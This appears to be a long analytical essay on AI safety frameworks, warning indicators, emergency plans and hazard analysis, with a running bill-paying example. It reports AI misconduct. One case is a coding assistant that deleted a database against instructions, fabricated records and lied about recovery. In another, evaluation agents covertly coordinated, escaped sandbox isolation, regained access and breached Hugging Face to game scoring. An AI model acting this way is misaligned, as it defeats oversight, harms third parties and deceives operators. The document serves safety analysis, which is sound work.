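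After the first two steps, planners can take the other three in any order. The firm can then pair a signpost with a hedge to create a decision point. For example, if 20 volunteers approve an altered bill, the head of customer support reports it that day, and the duty manager decides by noon the next day whether to turn on the delay.

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues write that no short-term result could prove it, and that even watching one plan for years would not be enough without a rival plan to compare it with. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and report that the Army's doctrine and personnel staffs had used it. That is a low standard, which the analysis of competing hypotheses also met before psychologists tested it. Still, the method takes little effort, and it seems unwise to build a payment system on an unexamined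 assumption about tired people tapping "yes".

### From if-then commitments to safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its most advanced models and responding to the results. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

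The policy rested on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such commitments, pointed out that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears, so a conditional pause could win wider support than an immediate one. In 2026, a commenter quoted this argument back to Karnofsky under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post defending Anthropic's retreat from firm commitments.

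Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one by December 2025. Of those twelve frameworks, nine included capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

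Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, current when METR compared the documents, has two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also current at the time, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, for automated AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions.

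Anthropic has moved furthest from its original design. Anthropic (2026) explained why when it released version 3.0 of its policy in February. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later thresholds might also be impossible for one company to implement alone.

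Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. It now publishes its detailed safety goals as targets and grades itself against them.

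### The parts of a decision point

The table compares these frameworks with a military decision point. Its example for Anthropic is the threshold for automated AI research, which the company said in November 2026 had been met.

| Part | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic, for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Specified, mostly in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice making a known biological weapon | Specified: models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress |
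| Observer | Mainly the developer's own staff | Anthropic's staff, with outside review of its risk reports |
| Decider | Company leaders and internal safety bodies | Senior executives, the board and a trust that oversees the company |
| Prepared action | Partly specified: safeguards that reduce the risk enough | Specified as programmes of work on security, monitoring and testing, with no required pause |
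| Deadline | At OpenAI, before release or, at the higher level, during development | No dates beside the threshold, but a separate roadmap has target dates for some goals |

OpenAI's deadlines are the clearest part of any of these plans, because anyone can see when a company releases a model. OpenAI's prepared action is harder to check. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and people can disagree about whether it has done so. An order to move the reserve to the bridge is much easier to check because it specifies an action rather than a result.

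A weak point in all three frameworks is that companies measure their own models. A commander's scouts also work for the commander, but the commander has a strong reason to want bad news early, because it will otherwise emerge when the enemy acts. A company may lose revenue if it finds that it has crossed a threshold, while any harm may fall mostly on other people. Outside review helps, and Anthropic has gone further than most in allowing it.

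### Anthropic's threshold decision in November 2026

Anthropic's policy counts the automated-research threshold as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate. The company compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

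"Doubling" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9$). Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that progress had only about doubled.

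METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Put into Anthropic's example, those figures give yearly gains of

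$$9^{1.5} = 27, \qquad 9^{1.9} \approx 65, \qquad 9^{2.8} \approx 470$$

The threshold of 81 lies well inside that range. Under a rule based on the best estimate, Anthropic had not quite reached it, but a cautious rule based on the top of the range would already have required action. The policy doesn't specify which rule to use, so the company had to rely on judgement even though its trigger was a number.

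The earlier reports had the same uncertainty. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the staff survey was weak. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR had compared the new assessment with the policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold.

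Anthropic announced its determination on 10 November in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

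Allowing expectations to count was sensible because, like a commander's scouts, they can give early warning. A speedup in research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model, and the safeguards then take months to build. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, it announced this almost four months later. At double the pace, that delay covers about eight months of progress at the old rate.

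But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. METR says the redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models, among other things. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the redacted details could help others go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but it doesn't explain why a regulator or another trusted body shouldn't see them.

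The plan came closest to failing on its prepared action. At this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal red team that is better at getting past its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reads the plan as saying these measures should be in place by the time the company reaches the threshold. In the November amendment Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having reached it. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, from UA.News, reports that a week earlier the company was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over development. Military staff would not normally wait until the decision point to begin rewriting a branch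 plan.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed its goal for internal red teaming against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. The company had set that date in February, along with a way to judge success. One completed goal is weak evidence, but it suggests that deadlines can work when a company sets them for itself.

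### The training delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January.

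The delay came 20 days after the threshold decision but probably wasn't a planned response to it. Anthropic's list of measures at the threshold doesn't include a pause, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company's original prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a recent decision to delay a new model's training by more than a month. If this was the same delay, Anthropic chose it at least two weeks before declaring the threshold met. The company had used a freedom it clarified in April, to pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy didn't require it.

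Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The piece is openly hostile, but it concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a milder version of the complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

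Another measure Amodei announced comes closer to what Adler wanted. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The trigger, the action and the duration are fixed in advance, but safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

The main argument for a fixed trigger is that people decide badly when they have a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic made its threshold decision nine days before its stock market debut, which followed the largest initial public offering on record. There is no evidence that the listing affected the decision, and Anthropic disclosed the bad news in its prospectus, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. But if the rule had been settled years earlier, outsiders would not have had to wonder whether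 the listing played a part.

Fixed commitments also let other people make plans. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's old promises when making important decisions, and that withdrawing them made later agreements between companies and governments harder to trust. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an earlier case in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before reaching the third, but it released a model at the third level without fully defining the fourth. The company told Obsolete that a revision in October 2024 had changed the requirement.

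Anthropic's experience also gives good reasons to rely on judgement. Its first policy required tests every three months. Once, it finished them three days late because its staff were improving them, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The rule had begun to reward finishing tests on time over doing them well. Karnofsky, who advocated the 2026 changes, had come to think that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals would do more good. A company that stops alone may also let a less careful competitor take the lead. This argument suits every company that makes it, but that doesn't make it false.

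Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the if-then commitment that Anthropic made in 2023, but it would apply to every developer and somebody else would enforce it. If the problem with the original commitment was that one company couldn't keep it alone, a law is the obvious remedy. The thresholds would still be ambiguous, and somebody would still have to decide what to do when an estimate falls close to a threshold.

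Military plans specify when a commander must make a decision but leave the choice to the commander. Anthropic committed to more than this in its 2023 policy, under which reaching a threshold was supposed to determine the action. Its present policy is weaker than the military approach because it sets no deadline for a decision once the threshold is reached. A developer could adopt the military approach without knowing in advance exactly which safeguards it will need. It could commit to act on the upper end of an estimate, let an outside body see the full evidence, and publish its decision and reasons within 30 days.

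An automatic action makes more sense when waiting could do serious harm and a false alarm would do little. For the bill-paying firm, delaying first payments to new accounts by a day would annoy some customers and make a few bills late, but each hour of waiting to impose that delay could send fraudsters more money that can't be recovered. The firm could let the software impose the delay automatically if complaints pass a set number. Stopping every payment can make people lose their insurance, so a person should make that decision by a set deadline, with a deputy to decide if they are unavailable.

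## Warning signs, emergency response and review after an incident

A prepared response helps only if somebody notices in time that the emergency has begun. In 1973, Israel's analysts explained away the warning signs of an attack. To avoid this mistake, intelligence services write down in advance what they would expect to see if an enemy were preparing to attack, a practice they call indications and warning.

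### Listing the signs in advance

US intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning early in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and equipment build-ups. An army that means to attack has to move fuel and ammunition first, and outsiders can often see this. Analysts find such a movement harder to dismiss if they agreed beforehand that it would be a bad sign.

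Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt the practice to situations in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Their report, for the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. It proposes seven indicators:

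- deceiving people
- manipulating vulnerable users or the system's operators
- scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim while appearing obedient
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an aim that matched the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

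Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. It is easy to establish that the statement was false, but much harder to show that the assistant was trying to avoid correction. A model that simply makes things up could have produced the same records.

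The institute also proposes six warning levels, condensed here.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products already in use, or several research findings that point to one indicator |
| 3, high | Several such incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
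| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The levels are hard to apply. The deleted database was an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2, but by the institute's reading it involved three indicators, concealment, and harm, which suggests Level 4. The institute joins many of its conditions with "and/or", so two careful readers could disagree by two levels. It also takes no position on which level the world has reached.

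Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that control might fail in a way that nobody has listed. They also acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere and may act faster than people can respond. An armoured division, by contrast, takes days to reach a border, which gives analysts time to argue about what they are seeing.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A warning sign is useful only if it is much more common in an emergency than at other times. Suppose the firm behind the bill-paying assistant counts complaints about payments to unfamiliar accounts, and receives an average of two on an ordinary day and eight on a day with a real fault. Suppose also that real faults occur on four days a year. If complaints arrive independently, the firm can calculate how well an alarm would perform at different complaint thresholds.

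| Complaints in a day that set off the alarm | False alarms a year | Faults missed, out of 4 a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 52 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 0.8 | 35% |
| 8 or more | 0.4 | 1.8 | 85% |

At the middle setting, the alarm catches 81 percent of faults, or about 3.2 a year. It also goes off on 1.7 percent of the 361 ordinary days, or about six times. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

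$$\frac{3.2}{3.2 + 6.0} \approx 0.35$$

If an alarm goes off on fewer than 2 percent of ordinary days, about two in three of its warnings are still false, because ordinary days far outnumber dangerous ones.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right setting depends on what the alarm triggers. If four complaints prompt someone to read them, 52 false alarms a year take perhaps an hour a week. If the alarm stops everyone's payments, even six false alarms a year are too many. The firm can have a minor response at four complaints and a more disruptive one at eight. To reduce both kinds of error, it needs a better signal, such as mismatches from the payee-name check it was already considering as a hedge.

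Nobody can yet do this calculation for loss of control. It would require knowing how often a system that deceives its testers goes on to escape control. The institute's indicators are a reasonable list of things to investigate, but they aren't enough to estimate its probability.

### The parts of an emergency plan

An alarm is of little use if the person who hears it doesn't know what to do next. An emergency plan settles at least five things in advance, and the table applies them to the bill-paying assistant.

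| Part | Question | The firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the plan? | Eight complaints in a day, or any report from the bank |
| Incident commander | Who is in charge? | The duty manager, with two named deputies, day and night |
| Authority | What may the commander do without asking? | Return to the previous model, pay only bills that match last month's, or stop all payments |
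| Communications | Who needs to know, and how soon? | The bank and the model's developer within an hour, and customers the same day |
| Recovery | Who may restart the app, and on what evidence? | The chief executive, once staff have found the cause and traced every affected payment |

The role of incident commander exists so that one person makes the decisions and everyone knows who that person is. The commander need not be the most senior person or the best engineer. It helps to give the decision to restart to someone else, because a tired commander who has been taking angry calls all night will want the emergency to be over.

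A plan should also specify what happens if nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a rule, which the company adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That makes sense for an internal experiment, where a mistaken pause wastes some computing time. A full stop at the bill-paying firm would also hurt its customers, so when in doubt the firm would do better to fall back to paying only familiar bills.

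### From RAND's proposals to circuit breakers

Companies can write plans for their own products fairly easily. Planning is harder for governments, because they may have to respond to a system that somebody else built and that nobody can switch off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems.

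These are mostly proposals to create plans. Later work gives more detail on what the plans might contain. The institute's warning levels are one attempt to supply the missing thresholds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what to do after control has been lost, and separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists.

For accidents, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that operators install in advance and can quickly reset, like a halt in stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For a system that resists, which would adapt to a fixed response, Gruetzemacher wants authorised officials to escalate step by step. They would first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and data centres. The last step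 would be to shut down power and factories, despite the catastrophic damage to people. In either case, responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or the emergency will begin again.

Gruetzemacher also wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders who expect a shutdown to be survivable are more likely to order one. This is a good argument, and the preparations would be useful in other disasters too. But the proposal leaves out detection and verification, the problems Somani and colleagues found least settled. An official would need to be very sure that the AI system was the cause before cutting off a region's electricity.

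The division between accidents and resistance is also less clear in practice. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they were seeking independence from people. Yet when the company closed one of their routes to the internet, they found another, so a circuit breaker designed for an accident would have interrupted them for only a day or two.

### What companies report about plans and drills

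For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a graded comparison of leading AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, researchers asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place:

- the tested ability to return every user to an earlier model within 12 hours
- the tested ability to restrict a model's functions worldwide
- at least one full live drill in the past year
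- a written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- round-the-clock contacts with the relevant government agencies

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five. OpenAI wrote its own answer, which described plans, on-call staff and the ability to roll back a model but did not mention drills. Anthropic referred the researchers to its published policies. The published table shows no answer from xAI or Google DeepMind, although both replied to other parts of the survey.

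The companies' answers are weak evidence of how ready they are. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet notes that Z.ai had not published a formal plan, so outsiders had only the company's word for its drill. A company that declines to tick a box may have a good plan that its lawyers don't want to describe. Only OpenAI pointed to a real use of its measures. It had rolled back a GPT-4o update after finding that it flattered users too much.

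The answers had hardly changed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence gathered up to 3 June. OpenAI again reported escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but the survey could not test whether this plan would work. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents that would later break into Hugging Face, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

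### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the National Law Review, they have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The state will begin publishing anonymous annual summaries by January 2027.

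The definition of an incident is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three types:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage

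The statute adds a fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to act in an emergency. California Assembly staff noted that an earlier draft, unlike the previous bill SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, and the final law does not require this either.

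*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of several jurisdictions. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with other deadlines for other harms. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign must show in another way that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report early. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. China's official emergency guidelines for AI services define four levels of severity and four phases from prevention to recovery.

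Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported depends on these definitions. It injured nobody, so California's duty would apply only if it fitted the fourth type, which lawyers could dispute because the agents were taking a hacking test. The EU's five-day deadline fits better because it covers a serious breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI told the public the day after linking the attack to its agents, sooner than either rule would have required.

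Neither set of rules would normally lead to a report of a near miss like the alert of 27 June, although a warning would have done the most good then. They would also do little for customers of the bill-paying assistant, because the firm doesn't develop advanced models and a misdirected rent payment is far below any of these thresholds.

### The after-action review

The US Army began using after-action reviews in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. Soon after an exercise, the people who took part meet to discuss what they intended to happen, what happened, why, and what they will change. They settle the facts before they discuss causes, because people who start with the cause tend to remember only the facts that fit it. Junior soldiers have to be free to contradict their officers, because the officers were often elsewhere at the time. The review also has to be separate from discipline,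 or people will leave out their own mistakes.

The July 2026 incident is a good case for these questions because OpenAI published a long account and let outsiders investigate part of it. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

The events began in May, two months before the break-in, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Some also found a way through it to the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the on-call staff traced to agents using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, the server crashed on 4 July, and investigators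 then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The company rebuilt the server, closed the known gaps and resumed its tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack reached the company's live systems on 11 July. OpenAI didn't detect the problem until a new alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in by an attacker it couldn't yet name.

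Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents could already produce the expected answers by a shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says their main motive was to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible, and rewarding it for doing so, would address either motive.

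OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the tests for good, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time some of them saw something seriously wrong. The leaders who handled the July server failure did not understand the significance of the message board, which another team had seen in May. They treated the failure as a server security problem and repaired the server, while the agents that had caused the problem went back to work. Agents that gain internet access without permission fit one of the indicators that the Institute for Security and Technology had published in February. Staff had seen this sign, so a list of signs would not have been enough without a rule for how to respond.

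The changes OpenAI announced fit this diagnosis. Besides the 30-minute rule, the company is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It has isolated its test systems more tightly and made wider use of software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident. Like the mail filter that did well on forgeries its engineers had already seen, the monitor needs to be tested on something new. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and staff will not keep to the 30-minute rule for long if false alarms are frequent.

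### Who investigates

Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. That is quick for such a complicated event, but other companies running similar tests might have wanted a short warning about shared servers much sooner.

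Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, with more than 1,000 full transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but say they stand by their findings.

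The larger limitation is that they were not asked to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and their questions concerned the agents, not the staff. The independent evidence therefore explains why an agent joined the attack but not why a person let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI describes that decision in one sentence and gives no reason for it. An army unit would regard the decision as the main subject of its review. The company says it is still reviewing how it responded, and "with the benefit of hindsight" accepts that some early signals should have led it to act sooner.

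The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record incidents involving AI agents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. METR's proposal focuses on what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. Investigators should be able to examine staff decisions just as closely, including ordinary ones that seemed reasonable at the time.

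### What a rollback can and cannot undo

A rollback, which returns software to an earlier version, is often the first remedy in an emergency plan. It worked well for OpenAI's flattering model because most of the harm would have come from the model's future responses. It works less well when an AI product has already acted in the world, because restoring the earlier version does not undo those actions.

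Suppose an update makes the bill-paying assistant misread changed account numbers, as in the Friday exercise, and the firm returns to the old model on Saturday morning.

| What the update affected | What a rollback does |
|---|---|
| How the app reads the next bill | Restores the old behaviour, including any old faults that the update had fixed |
| Account numbers the faulty version saved to users' approved lists | Nothing, unless the firm also restores or corrects the lists |
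| Payments waiting to go out | Nothing, unless the firm cancels them and prepares them again |
| Payments already sent | Nothing. The firm must ask the bank and the recipients, who may refuse |
| Late fees, bounced rent and lapsed insurance | Nothing. The firm can offer compensation and write to the landlord or insurer |

The saved account numbers are the easiest item to overlook. Replacing a model does not delete what it saved, so the old model would read the numbers from the approved list and keep paying the wrong people, because the app allows payments to anyone on the list without confirmation. OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

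The firm also needs an earlier version to return to, which the developer may have withdrawn or may take a day to restore. A developer can also lose track of its own copies. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the models behind the attack, but six days later they found one more copy. A developer can't withdraw a model it has released for anyone to download.

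Before anything goes wrong, the firm should test how much it can reverse. It could make a dozen small payments between its own accounts, declare them mistaken and try to recover them. A colleague could switch the test app to the old model and check what remains in the approved lists. The operators of the coding assistant that deleted a database lost time because they believed its false claim that the data could not be restored. If they had tried a restoration the month before, they would have known it was possible and would not have needed to ask the assistant.

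## Hazard analysis from military system safety to AI

A hazard analysis looks for the causes of an accident before it happens, while the design is still easy to change, whereas an incident review starts from an accident that has already happened. After the Atlas silo explosions, the US Air Force required its missile contractors to do hazard analyses, and the American armed forces now share a standard for them.

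### The US military standard

The definition of a hazard quoted in SEBoK comes from MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendment extended the standard to cover harm to civilians, partly to encourage features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. "Civilians" here means people caught up in military operations, not customers.

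DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new version, 882F, if a defence standards council approved. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of safety rules dated 1 May 2026, still refers to the amended E version.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme documents its approach, identifies hazards and assesses the risk of each. It then chooses safeguards, installs them and checks that they work. Someone with the right authority accepts the remaining risk, and the programme keeps looking for new hazards until it disposes of the system. Engineers give each hazard one of four severity levels, which take into account environmental damage as well as the harms below.

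| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one day's work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

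They also give the hazard a probability level and look up the combination in a risk matrix. The figures in brackets are the standard's examples, which a programme may replace.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
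| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also a level called "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings, however good, can't move a hazard to this level.

A probability means little until someone says what it is a probability per. It could be per flight hour, per missile firing or over the life of one item. Suppose the bill-paying assistant gets one bill in 10,000 wrong. Per bill, that is remote. A customer with 120 bills a year has a yearly chance of at least one error of

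$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{120} \approx 0.012$$

which is probable. Across all 100,000 customers the firm would see about 100 errors a month, which is frequent. If the harm is negligible, the same fault is a low risk per bill and a medium risk per customer. The standard requires programmes to write down their numerical definitions, and this is a good reason to read them.

Each cell of the matrix also covers a very wide range of risks. A loss of $1 million with a probability of one in a million has an expected cost of $1. A loss of just under $10 million with a probability of just under 1 in 1,000 has an expected cost of nearly $10,000. Both are critical and remote, so both are medium risks. The matrix is useful for deciding how senior a person should look at a hazard, but it is poor for ranking hazards.

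The severity levels don't suit the bill-paying firm. A pensioner who loses $20,000 to a fraudster has suffered a negligible loss on this scale. The loss may not even count, because the standard's definition of monetary loss covers repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines but doesn't mention a customer's missing money. Programmes may adopt their own definitions with formal approval, and the firm should do the same. It might call a loss catastrophic if a family loses its home, critical if it exceeds a month's income (as the pensioner's would), marginal if a payment bounces, and negligible if the firm can correct it within a day.

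### Removing a hazard before warning about it

MIL-STD-882E lists safeguards in decreasing order of effectiveness. The table applies the list to invoices that a fraudster has forged.

| Order of preference | Possible safeguard for the bill-paying assistant |
|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | Pay only companies in a directory that the bank has verified |
| Change the design to reduce the risk | Cap payments to any new account at $200 for the first month |
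| Add a device that interrupts the accident | Block a payment if the payee's name doesn't match the account |
| Add a warning | Show the old and new account numbers together |
| Rely on signs, procedures and training | E-mail customers advice on recognising forged invoices |

Unlike a warning, which works only if somebody notices it and responds correctly every time, a verified directory works even if the customer is tired. The firm's current design depends mainly on the customer reading a confirmation screen, so its main safeguard is near the bottom of the list. For hazards that could be catastrophic or critical, the standard advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

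However, the order is easy to evade because designers may move down the list whenever a better safeguard isn't "feasible" within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The verified directory would exclude the plumber and most other small businesses, so a product manager could fairly call it infeasible. The order at least requires the manager to say so and explain why.

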